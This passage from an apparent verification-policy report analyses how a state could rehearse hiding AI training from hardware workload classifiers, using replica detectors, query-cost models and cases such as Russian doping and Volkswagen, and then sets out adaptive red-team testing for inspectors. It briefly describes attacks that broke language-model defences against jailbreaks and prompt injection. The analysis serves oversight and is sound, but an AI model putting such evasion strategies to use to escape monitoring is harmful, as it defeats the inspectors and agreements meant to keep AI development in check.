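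The host can easily fix this by testing the 21 variants again. A second round of five runs each would leave about one variant that passed by luck, and a third round would probably remove it. The whole search would take about 1,600 short runs, or over 130 GPU-hours at Rahman and Tajdari's average. The rule of three applies only to runs made after the host chooses a variant, because the runs that led to the choice shouldn't count as evidence that the variant works.

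The same error can recur at the confirmation stage. A variant with a true detection rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 runs unflagged. If the host puts ten such variants through confirmation, there is about a 40% chance that at least one is never flagged, and the host would then wrongly believe that this variant's detection rate was below 1%.

Overrating is harder to correct when a variant does well because it exploits some accident of the replica that the real detector does not share. More trials on the same replica do not help, since they only measure the replica more precisely. The same problem arises in attacks on image classifiers. *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* (2020) shows that attacks developed on surrogate models with less training than usual overfit less to the surrogate and work more often on the unseen target.

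### What a replica costs

The host can take much of what it needs from published research, including Rahman and Tajdari's code, Kimpson's recordings, and all 1,610 of Gargiulo and Kulp's power recordings, 680 of which are of disguised training. Gargiulo, Kulp and Kimpson took their measurements on a chip hosted by Amodo Design, whose Side Channel Cloud service offers security researchers GPUs already fitted with measuring instruments. A state with its own chips would not need this service, but it makes this kind of practice possible for people who have neither the chip nor the probe.

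Kimpson has in effect shown how easily an outsider can build a replica. As a baseline for his own method, he rebuilt Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier from its published design, using 300 new five-second recordings, or 25 minutes of signal. The copy scored 0.933 on macro-F1, which averages performance over the classes and has a maximum of 1. Gargiulo and Kulp reported 0.955 for the original. The two tests held out different things, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but the copy is clearly not a poor one.

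The instruments don't need to be exceptional either. When Gargiulo and Kulp reduced their recordings from about ten million samples a second to 38,000, their classifier's accuracy fell only from 97% to 95%.

### How far the host can trust it

A replica can differ from the deployed detector in chip model, noise and scale, and published results are relevant to each.

Rahman and Tajdari trained their classifier on one type of chip and tested it on another. Accuracy stayed above 90% when both were data-centre chips. Classifiers trained on consumer graphics cards often scored below 50% on data-centre chips, so a host that practised on gaming hardware would learn little. When they trained on eight types of chip and tested on the ninth, accuracy was at least 99% every time. These results show that the ordinary signature of training carries over from chip to chip. Because all the tests used undisguised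 work, they don't show whether a disguise tuned against one chip would work on another. There is no evidence on transfer between chips for the power probe, because its published tests used a single chip. The host can avoid most of this problem by practising on the same model of chip that the inspector monitors.

Noise is harder to avoid. Kimpson set his 95% cut-off so that 5% of permitted windows in one day's recordings exceeded it. In the previous day's recordings, from the same chip and probe, 0.6% exceeded it while the chip was generating text and 0.1% while it was idle. If a detector's false-alarm rate can move by a factor of eight or more from one day to the next, a disguise that barely passes on the replica may fail on the real system. A careful host would want a wide margin, and white-box knowledge would let it measure that margin.

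Rahman and Tajdari tested nothing larger than a single machine with eight chips. They caught at least 99.6% of disguised training spread over several chips, because the traffic between chips revealed it. They expect training across many machines to remain distinctive for the same reason. A host that has rehearsed only on small nodes therefore knows least about training across many machines, which is the kind of run it most wants to hide.

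Private trials are of limited value to the host because its replica may be misleading. Suppose the host thinks there is a 20% chance that its variant evades the replica but would be caught by the real detector, with a 43% chance of detection each day. However many clean trials it runs, its chance of getting through 90 days undetected cannot rise much above 80%. If exposure would lose the host ten times what it would gain by cheating, a 20% risk is enough to deter it. Running the variant live would quickly show whether the replica was misleading, since if it was, the real detector would catch the variant within five days with a probability of about 94%. But by then the host would already have taken nearly all of the 20% risk.

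An inspector may therefore gain more by keeping the host unsure how accurate its replica is than by raising the detection rate on known disguises by a few percentage points. Doing the analysis away from the host's site helps, because otherwise the host is unsure only about noise and scale.

In response to the replica argument, Cankaya argues that the attacker must get through every layer of the system at once, on every attempt, and must find a weakness that open testing has missed. Rahman and Tajdari similarly expect the burden of evasion to add up when several layers of sensors watch the same work. How much this helps depends on whether the host can rehearse against the extra layers. If 1 variant in 100 beats each of two classifiers, and success against one is independent of success against the other, only 1 in 10,000 beats both. The host would need about 30,000 variants for a 95% chance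 of finding one. At five minutes each, that is 2,500 GPU-hours, a hundred times the compute needed to search against one classifier but still less than a day's work for 128 chips. The host cannot rehearse 30,000 times in a laboratory against guards, cameras and surprise inspections.

### What a flagged attempt costs

Security researchers have a formula for the difference between a failure that someone sees and one that nobody sees. Most work on fooling a classifier by repeated queries had counted only the total number of queries. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argued that an attacker on a real security system pays far more for some queries than for others. They write the cost as

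cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged

where Q_total is the number of queries, c₀ is the small price of making one, Q_flagged is the number that the system labels as bad, and c_flagged is the much larger price of being noticed. From the moderation policies of Facebook and Twitter, they guessed that a flagged query costs an attacker 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as one that passes.

In the earlier example, a host tries 300 variants and the detector flags 297. With c₀ set at 1 and c_flagged at 1,000, the formula gives a total of 297,300 for live trials and 300 for trials on a replica. The real ratio is probably larger for a state. Debenedetti and colleagues calculated that an attacker using ordinary methods would need about 25 accounts to get past a commercial filter for sexual images under rules like Facebook's, but a state has one seat in an agreement and cannot register another after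 its first violation.

They also found that half or more of the queries in existing attacks were flagged. By changing how the attacks search, they cut the number of flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3, though in some cases this took several hundred times as many queries in total. Against the commercial filter, their method needed 311 queries, of which 79 were flagged, while the earlier method needed 225, of which 172 were flagged. So even an attacker with no replica can reduce flagged queries by making more unflagged ones, but 79 flagged queries would still be far too many for a state that wants to stay covert.

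Attacks prepared on a surrogate avoid the second term of the formula, because *Defense That Attacks* (2025) defines a setting in which the attacker sends no queries to the target while preparing them. Debenedetti and colleagues call such attacks perfectly stealthy but say that they succeed less often, because the attacker has not fitted them to the target. They also note that building the surrogate from the target's own answers would bring the second term back, since the attacker would have to submit many examples that the target flags. The host can also avoid this if it can build its replica from vetted designs and published data.

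A host can also combine a replica of the classifier with live attempts against the real one. *Attacking deep networks with surrogate-based adversarial black-box methods is easy* (Lord, Mueller and Bertinetto, 2022) used one image classifier as a surrogate to guide an attack on another of a different design. The attack succeeded 99.9% of the time with a median of 6 queries to the target. Without a surrogate, the attacks that Debenedetti and colleagues compared needed medians of 328 to 9,731 queries, although on a different target and with a different measure of success. An attacker on an image classifier can change every pixel directly, whereas the host can only change its workload, which affects the readings indirectly through the chip's physics. The median of 6 therefore doesn't predict how many queries an attack on a workload classifier would need, but it does suggest that even a mediocre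 replica could replace most of the live attempts.

### Why watching for suspicious queries does not help

Operators of online classifiers can defend against repeated probing with stateful detection, which remembers earlier queries. Such a system usually reduces each query to a short description, compares it with stored descriptions of past queries, and bans the user or refuses to answer if it finds a close match (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023, *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*). This works because an attacker searching for the classifier's decision boundary has to submit many nearly identical inputs. Another version looks for accounts that submit many inputs close to the boundary.

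Stateful defences can react quickly. *MalProtect* (2023), a stateful defence for malware detectors, detected attacks after 5, 7 and 2 queries on three collections of software. Attackers' evasion rate was over 60% in most cases against earlier stateful defences, and at most about 18% against MalProtect.

Stateful defences look for series of similar queries. One weakness of using them to inspect data centres, even when the host probes the live detector, is that honest work also repeats itself. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives the example of stills from a security camera, which are so similar that they look like a series of probes. A chip that serves the same model all day would produce much the same effect. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues,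 2023) derives upper limits on how many attacks such a system can detect at a given rate of false alarms.

The other weakness is that refusals help the attacker. Feng and colleagues used them to learn what the defence counted as similar, and raised the success rate of attacks on four stateful defences from close to 0% to almost 100%. Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues (2023), in *The Adaptive Arms Race*, got past one of the strongest of the four without using refusals, and concluded that stateful defences are necessary but not sufficient. They also built a defence that withstood Feng and colleagues' attack.

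The defence cannot detect private trials because it stores only the queries that reached the deployed detector, and the host's 300 failures took place elsewhere. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019), which introduced the method, says that it cannot stop attacks prepared on another model and recommends combining it with a classifier trained to resist them.

Query monitoring could still make it riskier for a host to correct an imperfect replica with a few live probes. An inspector could record and ask about permitted jobs that repeatedly score just below the alarm threshold. Whether that would catch a host in time depends on how many probes the host needs. If it needs about six, as with Lord and colleagues' image classifiers, it might finish around when a monitor as quick as MalProtect would begin to react.

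## Cases in which the tested party could rehearse against the test

The calculations of what rehearsal is worth are hypothetical, because there is no public record of a state trying to deceive a workload classifier. But a Russian laboratory, a German carmaker and the customers of malware-scanning services are all on record as having practised against a test. A state that wants to test a nuclear weapon mostly cannot do this. Because the records include only cheats that were exposed, they can show how rehearsal worked and what ended it, but not how often it succeeded. The delays before exposure are probably also shorter than the average for all cheats, since some may never come to light.

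### The Moscow anti-doping laboratory

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) sets the rules for drug testing in sport and accredits the laboratories that analyse athletes' urine. One of these was in Moscow. In May 2016 its former director, Grigory Rodchenkov, told *The New York Times* that the laboratory had helped Russian athletes to cheat, and WADA appointed the law professor Richard McLaren to investigate. His first report concluded that the laboratory protected doped athletes through a "State-dictated failsafe system", according to the key findings in WADA's *The Independent Person Reports* (2018). McLaren's *The Independent Person 2nd Report* (2016) identified more than 1,000 athletes who appeared to have taken part in the scheme or benefited from it between 2011 and 2015.

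The Russian doping case is the closest match to a host with a workload classifier, because the state had the whole detector. Its laboratory had the instruments, methods and reporting thresholds, and entered the results into WADA's database. When a first screening found a banned drug, the laboratory asked the sports ministry whether to save the athlete. If the ministry said yes, the laboratory recorded the sample as clean. McLaren found more than 500 positive screenings that the laboratory had reported as negative.

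Forgery worked only on samples that the Moscow laboratory analysed. Another laboratory would test the samples at the 2012 London Olympics, so Russia needed its athletes to pass an honest test. The Moscow laboratory served as a replica of the London one. It took part in what McLaren calls washout testing, in which samples were collected weekly before the Games to check whether each athlete's drug levels would fall far enough in time. Athletes who became clean went to London. In the version used a year later, athletes who would not test clean stayed at home, so those who failed the rehearsal missed a competition but were not banned.

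The replica was good because Rodchenkov knew a great deal about the original. He followed the testing capabilities of other accredited laboratories, particularly the one in London, and reported on them to the Russian security service, the FSB. He had also developed a mixture of steroids that those laboratories could detect for a shorter time. Meanwhile, his team published respected research on detecting steroids, so the same expertise improved both the test and the evasion.

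No Russian athlete tested positive during the London Games, and the team won 82 medals. McLaren identified 38 competitors who had been on the washout lists. By his second report, the International Olympic Committee (IOC) had retested the stored London samples of 16 of them for traces that remain in the body longer, and five were positive. One was Yuliya Zaripova, who won the 3,000-metre steeplechase. The laboratory had recorded high levels of two steroids in her urine in July 2012. She passed in August, but her stored sample later failed.

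Sixteen athletes are too few to support a general failure rate, and nothing indicates that the IOC chose them at random. Still, the rehearsal predicted the 2012 results correctly but was a poor guide to the later retest. Rodchenkov had foreseen this because he had helped to develop the newer methods, and he warned the sports minister that retesting would cause trouble.

Similarly, an inspector who kept a data centre's readings could score them again with a classifier that did not exist when the host rehearsed. This remedy would be weaker, because the IOC can take back a medal years later, but a state that has finished a forbidden training run has the model and can copy it. Late discovery helps mainly if the prospect of it deters the state beforehand.

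Washout testing also prepared athletes only for the test that the laboratory was rehearsing. WADA had introduced the athlete biological passport, which tracks an athlete's values over time to find unexplained changes, and McLaren found that Russian coaches had paid little attention to it. Six athletes on the washout list later received sanctions because of their passports.

### How WADA's changes shaped the cheating

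The rehearsals for London left evidence. Athletes gave their practice samples in official kits with traceable numbers, and the laboratory recorded the results as negative in WADA's database. Anyone who seized a bottle could have compared its contents with the record.

Between May and July 2012, the World Anti-Doping Agency ordered targeted tests of Russian athletes, and in September it asked the Moscow laboratory to send 67 of the stored samples to a laboratory in Lausanne. Each sample was split between an A bottle, which the laboratory tests first, and a sealed B bottle, which it keeps in case of dispute. Grigory Rodchenkov, the Moscow laboratory's director, knew that ten of the samples contained drugs. He tampered with the A bottles but could not open the B bottles.

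One athlete whose samples still tested positive wrote to WADA in December 2012, alleging that A samples had been swapped and asking it to test all the B bottles. WADA did not test them. The Lausanne laboratory destroyed the samples in March 2013, although WADA had told it to keep them. The laboratory blamed an administrative misunderstanding, an explanation that an earlier WADA commission did not accept. Evidence that might have exposed the scheme was therefore in a foreign laboratory for months, nearly two years before the scandal broke.

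In response to the episode, the Russian ministry moved washout testing into unofficial containers, including baby bottles and Coke bottles, which left no numbers to audit. By February 2013, the FSB had worked out how to open the sealed B bottles. The laboratory then tried out sample swapping on two cyclists, on a limited number of athletes at a student games in Kazan that July, and on four or five at the Moscow athletics championships in August. These three trials came before the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, where the host state again ran the laboratory.

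McLaren describes a repeated pattern in which each action by WADA prompted a Russian reaction. When WADA required laboratories to upload the natural steroid profile of every sample from January 2014, the Moscow laboratory falsified some profiles and left others blank. An inspector who updates a workload classifier should expect the host to adapt in a similar way, because the host can practise on its replica before it next tries to evade the real classifier.

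Planning a surprise visit did not restore the inspectors' advantage. After the German broadcaster ARD aired a documentary about Russian doping in December 2014, WADA told the laboratory to keep all its samples and planned an unannounced inspection. The inspectors needed visas, and the ministry learned of the applications six days before the inspectors arrived. The FSB team opened bottles the next day, and Rodchenkov had 1,417 older samples destroyed. Inspectors of a foreign data centre would also need visas, unless they already lived in the country.

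Insiders exposed the scheme. ARD's film relied on them, and Rodchenkov supplied the hard drives and schedules that McLaren used to reconstruct the system. Laboratory work then confirmed much of the account. Of 26 bottles that Rodchenkov had listed as dirty, 25 had marks of tampering, and two samples from female ice hockey players at Sochi contained male DNA. The scheme ran for about three years between the first signs in 2011 and the documentary, and the bottle-opening team kept working until July 2015. WADA suspended the laboratory's accreditation that November, which ended the host's control of the detector.

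There is less physical evidence for washout testing than for swapping. Moscow destroyed the practice samples, and McLaren could not get the laboratory's server data. He relied on lists from Rodchenkov, a participant who risked deportation from the United States if he lied. The retests are the best independent support, since four of the five positives showed the same steroid as the lists. McLaren did not judge whether the evidence was sufficient against any single athlete.

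Training also differs from doping because it has no washout period. A drug leaves the body at a fairly regular rate, so the laboratory could forecast when an athlete would pass, and the athlete kept the muscle after the drug had gone. If the inspector collects readings continuously, the host has to hide training for as long as it runs. The Moscow method carries over better to an inspector who collects only occasionally, because a host that pauses training before a collection keeps all its progress.

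### Volkswagen and a published test cycle

Volkswagen knew every detail of the emissions test it cheated on, although it did not own the test. The fullest account of the regulator's side is *EPA Did Not Identify Volkswagen Emissions Cheating* (2018), an audit of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) by its Office of Inspector General. To sell a model in the United States, a carmaker must show that the car stays within pollution limits on five standard test cycles. A driver runs the car on rollers at speeds that federal regulations set out in advance. The main cycle lasts 1,874 seconds.

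The rules also made rehearsal compulsory, because the manufacturer runs the tests itself and submits the data. The EPA repeats some of the tests in its own laboratory in Michigan. A carmaker can therefore test a vehicle as often as it likes before the regulator sees it, and an honest one needs to. A ban on private trials could not have worked, and one would probably also fail for a host that wants to check its permitted work for false alarms.

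Volkswagen used its knowledge of the test procedure to detect when a car was being tested. According to the EPA notice quoted in Autocar's *VW emissions scandal*, the software monitored steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure, inputs that "precisely track the parameters of the federal test procedure". The car ran its full emission controls during a test and reduced them on the road. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* reports nitrogen oxide emissions of up to 40 times the standard and a total of about 590,000 affected vehicles from model years 2009 to 2016, including a second group with larger engines.

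Volkswagen only needed to know when someone was measuring, and did not have to find a way of driving that looked clean while polluting. For a host, the equivalent is knowing the detector's collection schedule. A host could exploit this knowledge if the inspector took readings at recognisable times or tested the detector on the host's chips on an agreed day. Kimpson's reference recordings are an example, since the host knows that they will define what counts as normal.

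Volkswagen sold cars with this software from model year 2009. The EPA got its first warning in 2014, when researchers at West Virginia University measured emissions from diesel cars in ordinary use for the International Council on Clean Transportation. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, after the EPA and California's air regulator demanded an explanation for the emissions. By January 2017, Volkswagen had agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties in the United States.

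The EPA told the auditors that it missed the fraud because light diesels were a very small part of the fleet, Volkswagen had not disclosed the software feature as the law required, and the agency relied on the standard cycles and had no controls that would detect this kind of device. Outside experts also told the auditors that regulators had not overlooked any clear red flags, according to Fox Business' *Audit*.

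The EPA Office of Inspector General lists cases involving defeat devices in light vehicles back to 1973, including one from 1974 in which Volkswagen failed to disclose two devices on about 25,000 cars. Some of these earlier cases may not have been deliberate, because a device can break the rules through poor design. Still, the agency knew for four decades that manufacturers could build cars to behave differently outside the test, and it kept using a test that could not detect this. An evaluator of a workload classifier has the same warning, and would have less excuse than the EPA had for testing it only on workloads that nobody has tried to disguise.

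The EPA changed its methods within a week of the notice. In a letter of 25 September 2015, reported by Automotive Fleet, it told all manufacturers to expect tests beyond the standard ones. These included variations on the standard cycles, new cycles, and portable instruments that measure emissions on the road. The emission limits stayed public, but the agency took away manufacturers' ability to tell a test from ordinary driving.

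The auditors concluded that this "special testing" had already caught violations by other manufacturers. They said it gives reasonable but not absolute assurance, and asked the EPA to do a formal risk assessment. They were judging the agency's procedures and had no way to count the devices that the new tests still miss.

The discovery depended on public access to Volkswagen's cars, which a university team could test on the road with its own instruments and without asking permission. A treaty inspector would lack this kind of independent check, because outside researchers cannot walk into a foreign state's data centre with a current probe. If the inspector's measurements are the only ones taken, nobody can notice if they are wrong.

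### Scanning services for malware

Malware writers have an even better replica than the Moscow laboratory, because they can buy the detector. Antivirus companies sell their products to anyone, and a buyer can run them on a private machine. Legitimate scanning sites let users check a file against many antivirus products at once, but they pass suspicious files on to the companies, which then learn to detect them. Some criminal services offered the same kind of scan without passing the files on.

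Scan4you ran from at least 2009 until 2016. Customers paid to upload files and learn which antivirus products flagged them, and the service promised not to share the files with the antivirus companies. For a workload classifier, the equivalent would be running workloads through it privately and seeing how it labels them. US prosecutors said that one customer tested malware on Scan4you that thieves later used to steal about 40 million payment card numbers from shops. In 2018 a US jury convicted one of the service's operators, Ruslans Bondars, and a judge sentenced him to 14 years in prison.

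The vendor could see some of the rehearsals. In 2012 the security company Trend Micro noticed computers in Latvia checking whether its service already blocked certain web addresses, minutes before attackers began to use those addresses. Part of the replica still ran on the vendor's servers, so every trial of that part was visible there. Rehearsals against a workload classifier would leave the same kind of clue if the host had to query the inspector's site to complete them, but none if the host had the whole program.

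Closing one service did not end the trade. In May 2025 authorities in the United States, the Netherlands and Finland took down AVCheck, which offered the same kind of checking, after investigators had made undercover purchases. These services advertised to customers, so their existence was hardly secret, but who ran them and which files people were testing stayed hidden for years. In both cases the recorded response came mainly from police and prosecutors. An inspector has no such option against a state, because the state's own police control the laboratory where the trials take place.

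The malware cases show that rehearsal can become a service that people routinely buy. Criminals could pay someone who maintained dozens of antivirus products instead of maintaining them themselves. A state could similarly have one national laboratory check disguised workloads for every data centre in the country, so it would have to pay for a good replica only once.

Malware is much easier to vary than a training job, though. A program's outward form can change a great deal while the harm it does stays the same, and each scan takes little time. A disguised training job must still do an enormous amount of arithmetic, and the disguise slows it down. The scanning services are good evidence that private trials are cheap and that people will pay for them, but poor evidence of how quickly a host would find a disguise that works.

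### Nuclear testing, where the rehearsal is the violation

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits nuclear explosions of any size. Its monitoring network detects vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans and the air, and radioactive material, and member states receive the data. A member state planning to cheat can therefore know where the stations are and how well they perform, and can study its own territory in the same records that the inspectors use.

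That knowledge is close to white-box, but it does not let the state privately test the whole act of hiding an explosion. To find out whether the network would miss an explosion, the state has to set one off, which is already the violation. Its attempts would all be live, and it could not fail 300 times in a laboratory first.

In 2012 a committee of the US National Academies judged in *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty: Technical Issues for the United States* that the treaty's monitoring network could detect explosions well below one kiloton anywhere in the world if the tester did not try to muffle them. A tester might muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, or hide it among mining blasts. The United States rehearsed the whole cavity method in Mississippi in 1966, before any treaty banned underground tests, and the signal was much weaker.

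The committee reasoned that Russia or China would need several tests of more than a kiloton to gain confidence in a new type of strategic weapon outside their past experience, and that monitors would probably detect tests of that size even if the state tried to conceal them. A single small test might go undetected, but the argument still held because each of the larger tests carried its own risk of detection. A compute agreement could borrow this reasoning. An inspector may tolerate missing a short disguised run if a useful model needs 90 days on 600 chips.

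The test-ban record provides little evidence about skilled evasion. The monitoring network detected all six of North Korea's declared tests between 2006 and 2017, but North Korea was not trying to hide them. The network has no confirmed detection of a concealed test. This could be because no state has tried to conceal one or because a state tried and succeeded, and the record alone does not show which.

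A state can also partly rehearse under the nuclear test ban. It can run computer simulations, test components without a nuclear yield, and set off chemical explosions to see how they register, but it cannot test the parts together in private. A host that wants to hide training can test the parts of its method together on a small scale, in the clusters that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored. Only a full-size trial resembles a nuclear test, since it needs hundreds of chips that the inspector would want to know about.

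Lowering the size at which monitoring begins would make the two cases more alike, but it would also mean inspecting many more small, harmless sites. The physics would still differ, because vibrations from an explosion cross borders and reach stations the tester does not control, whereas most of the signals a workload classifier uses have to be collected inside the host's building.

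## Testing a classifier against an attacker who knows how it works

An inspector cannot see the host practice evading a detector, but it can run the same exercise before relying on the detector. It gives a test team everything the host would have, asks the team to hide training, and measures how often the team succeeds. Researchers who study attacks on image classifiers and chatbots have run such tests for years, and they learned much of what they know from tests that went wrong.

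### How researchers learned to run the test

Most of this work concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier mislabels them. Designers change classifiers to resist such inputs, then attack these changed classifiers, called defences, and report how accurate they remain. Most attacks on images use the classifier's gradient, a list of numbers showing how much a small change to each pixel would raise or lower the classifier's score. The attacker changes the pixels slightly in the direction that helps most, recalculates the gradient and repeats.

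Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, re-tested nine defences from that year's International Conference on Learning Representations that were claimed to withstand a white-box attacker. In seven of them, a design feature made the gradient useless, sometimes by accident, so attacks that followed the gradient failed even though images that fooled the classifier still existed. Athalye and colleagues designed attacks that allowed for this, and beat six of the seven completely and the other in part. One group of designers had dismissed a stronger attack as computationally impossible and reported 32.8% accuracy, which fell to zero under Athalye and colleagues' attack. The remaining two of the nine held up. Their designers had already attacked them with strong methods, and one group had claimed only about 16% accuracy as a result.

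In *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, Athalye and Carlini (2018) used existing methods to reduce the accuracy of two defences published at a computer-vision conference to 0%. One defence's designers had tested it only against an attacker who did not know it was there.

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, turned these lessons into a checklist. They warned against following it mechanically, since some useless defences would probably pass every item. By 2020 nearly all new defences came with an adaptive test, compared with a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, picked 13 of these newer defences and got past all of them without new techniques. Many designers had tested their defence with an attack that beat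 an earlier one, without adapting the attack to their own. Even a careful test could greatly overestimate a defence. Tramèr and colleagues thought the designers of one defence "seemed to have done everything right", but a better attack cut the share of attacked images it classified correctly from 30% to 11%.

Defences for language models showed the same pattern. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 recent defences meant to stop people from extracting harmful answers or planting hidden instructions. They tuned general search methods to each defence and used a lot of computing power. They broke all 12, most of them with attacks that succeeded more than 90% of the time, although the designers of most had reported success rates near zero. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Shi, Lin and colleagues at Google DeepMind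 found that many defences did well on a fixed set of attacks but failed when the attacks were changed slightly.

These success rates do not predict how often a host would fool a workload classifier, because a host cannot edit readings as directly as these attackers edited pixels and text. The researchers also chose which defences to attack, so the failure rate among all defences may be lower. The gap between a designer's own test results and later independent ones is more likely to recur with workload classifiers, because it came from how people ran the tests.

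### The steps of the test

The inspector first fixes everything that affects the detector's verdict, including the sensor settings, features, parameters, threshold and the rule that turns flags into alarms. If the threshold could still change, the inspector might report a detection rate measured at a low threshold and a false-alarm rate measured at a high one.

It should also run known training to check that the frozen detector works at all, which Kimpson calls a positive control. One of his monitors had a badly set threshold. Like a good monitor, it raised no alarms on permitted work, but it flagged only 0.17% of undisguised training windows, compared with 100% for the working version. An easy control can miss a fault, however. With a different fault, the monitor still flagged more than 99% of undisguised training but none of a hidden run that shared the chip with inference. The controls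 should therefore include training that closely resembles permitted work.

Next, the inspector gives the test team everything on its list of what the host could know. For a white-box test, this means a working copy of the detector, its source code, its training data, and the same model of chip and sensor. A written description is not enough. Carlini and colleagues report that in the 2018 re-test of nine defences, rebuilding the defences took five times as long as attacking them. A host that has had the detector in its building for years has already done that work, and a team that has to repeat it will look weaker than the host. If the detector depends on a secret random choice, such as when to take readings, the team should know the odds but not the outcome.

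The two sides of the test then agree on a budget of people, chips and time. Athalye and colleagues think artificially limiting an attacker's computing is meaningless, because a defence that takes ten seconds to beat is no more robust than one that takes one second. A limit would be especially misleading for a workload classifier because each trial takes so little computing. The attacking team should have more computing than it can use.

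The test depends on skilled people, who are harder to supply. Tramèr and colleagues argue that no automated tool can replace an attack that a person designs for one particular defence. They had attacked four of the same defences as AutoAttack, then the best automated tool, and on two of these their attacks succeeded completely while AutoAttack succeeded only partly. The testing team should also be separate from the designers, who find it easy to believe in something they have worked hard on. A state could keep a laboratory on the problem for years, while an inspector's test might last months. The testers should therefore report the resources they used along with the result, for example "six people found no evasion in four months", so that readers can judge it for themselves.

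The team now designs adaptive attacks, which Athalye and colleagues define as attacks built after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of it and limited only by the threat model. The team can start with published disguises, but Tramèr and colleagues regard these as no more than a sanity check, because someone can always build a weak defence that stops any one known attack. The same objection applies to the held-out strategy test, in which the inspector trains the classifier on all known strategies but one and tests it on that one. This shows whether the classifier copes with a disguise it has not seen. But nobody designed that disguise against that classifier, so the test gives little evidence of how the classifier would perform against a host that studies it first.

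To check its own results, the team should try its methods on a detector that it knows to be weak, since a method that fails there is probably broken. It should also confirm that each disguised workload still trains a model, and measure how much progress the model makes per chip-hour, because a job that evades the detector by no longer training a model is useless to a cheating host.

If the inspector changes the detector in response to the team's findings, the earlier results apply only to the old version, and the team has to design new attacks against the new one. Testing must therefore end with an attack and no further repair, whereas Rahman and Tajdari ended their final round by retraining. Repairs can also work poorly. One defence that Tramèr and colleagues studied kept 32% accuracy after its designers retrained it on attacks, while the same kind of model retrained without the defence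 kept more than 40%. The attacks its designers used for retraining were probably too weak to help much.

Repeated testing takes money and time. Google DeepMind continuously runs a set of adaptive attacks against past, current and future versions of its Gemini models. An inspector would need something similar if devices had to install an update every three months, as the flexHEG proposal suggests, because each version would need its own test before the next one replaced it.

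### Reporting the lowest rate instead of the mean

Suppose the team tries three strategies, and the detector flags 100% of attempts with strategy A, 95% with B and 43% with C. The mean is 79%, but a host that knows these figures will use C every time, and the detector will catch it 43% of the time. If the inspector adds seven more strategies that the detector always flags, the mean rises to 94%, but the detector is no better and the host still uses C.

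The choice of strategy can depend on the job as well. Suppose disguise X is flagged 20% of the time on small models and 100% on large ones, and disguise Y has the opposite results. Each averages 60%. A host that uses X for small models and Y for large ones is caught only 20% of the time. If d(s, w) is the detection rate for strategy s on workload w, the misleading figure is

min over s of [mean over w of d(s, w)] = 60%

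and the useful figure is

mean over w of [min over s of d(s, w)] = 20%.

Athalye and colleagues recommend the second formula, which lets the attacker choose the best attack for each input.

Finding the lowest detection rate requires a limit on how much speed the host can give up, because a host willing to give up enough can always evade detection. The table gives invented results for a detector with a false-alarm rate of 2%, and adds strategy D, in which the host trains only in rare, brief moments.

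| Strategy | Detection, query access | Detection, gray-box | Detection, white-box | Training speed lost | Length of a 90-day run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 100% | 100% | 10% | 100 days |
| B | 98% | 97% | 95% | 40% | 150 days |
| C | 85% | 70% | 43% | 60% | 225 days |
| D | 2% | 2% | 2% | 97% | 3,000 days |

The detector flags D no more often than it flags permitted work. But D stretches a 90-day run to more than eight years, which would be of little use to the host, and finishing in 90 days would take about 33 times as many chips. An inspector could decide before the test to ignore any strategy that stretches a 90-day run beyond a year. The main result would then be a detection rate of 43% at a 60% loss of speed and a 2% false-alarm rate.

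The columns for weaker attackers show how much secrecy improves detection. Against strategy C, hiding the parameters raises detection from 43% to 70%, and hiding the design as well raises it to 85%. These gains last only while the information stays secret, and if the host obtains the parameters, the white-box column applies from that day. The query-access column also needs a note giving the number and type of queries.

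A very low detection rate can come from chance. Suppose a team runs 20 strategies ten times each, and the detector's true rate against every one of them is 95%. The chance that it will flag at least one strategy in eight or fewer of its ten runs is about 83%. The team should therefore rerun the strategy with the lowest rate and report the result of the new runs, as a host should retest its best variant.

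The inspector should measure the false-alarm rate as carefully as the detection rate. Kimpson's monitor raised no alarms while the chip generated text, but that test lasted only 0.475 hours. By the rule of three, the true rate could be as high as 6.3 alarms an hour. The inspector should also test the detector on permitted workloads that were not in its training data, particularly after it has been retrained on disguised workloads. One version of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier, trained on disguised workloads, flagged every window in which Kimpson's chip was reading prompts for a language model, which is a normal part of inference.

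### Signs that the test was too weak

One successful disguise is enough to prove that a detector can be beaten, but testing can't prove that no disguise would work. The lowest detection rate that a team finds is therefore an upper limit on the true minimum. Random trials do little to find a detector's weak points, which may be rare. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails once in a billion random trials, a million trials have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure. A deliberate search works better, and several patterns in the results show when a team has searched poorly.

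A white-box attack should do at least as well as a query-only one, because a white-box attacker can ignore the extra knowledge and copy whatever the query-only attacker does. If the white-box attack does worse, it is flawed. In one of the 2018 defences, the designers' white-box attack reduced accuracy to 80%, while images they had prepared on a different model, with less knowledge of the target, reduced it to 67%. Athalye and colleagues later reduced it to 30%. Equal results are a milder warning, because both teams may have found the best available disguise, or the white-box team may not have used what it knew.

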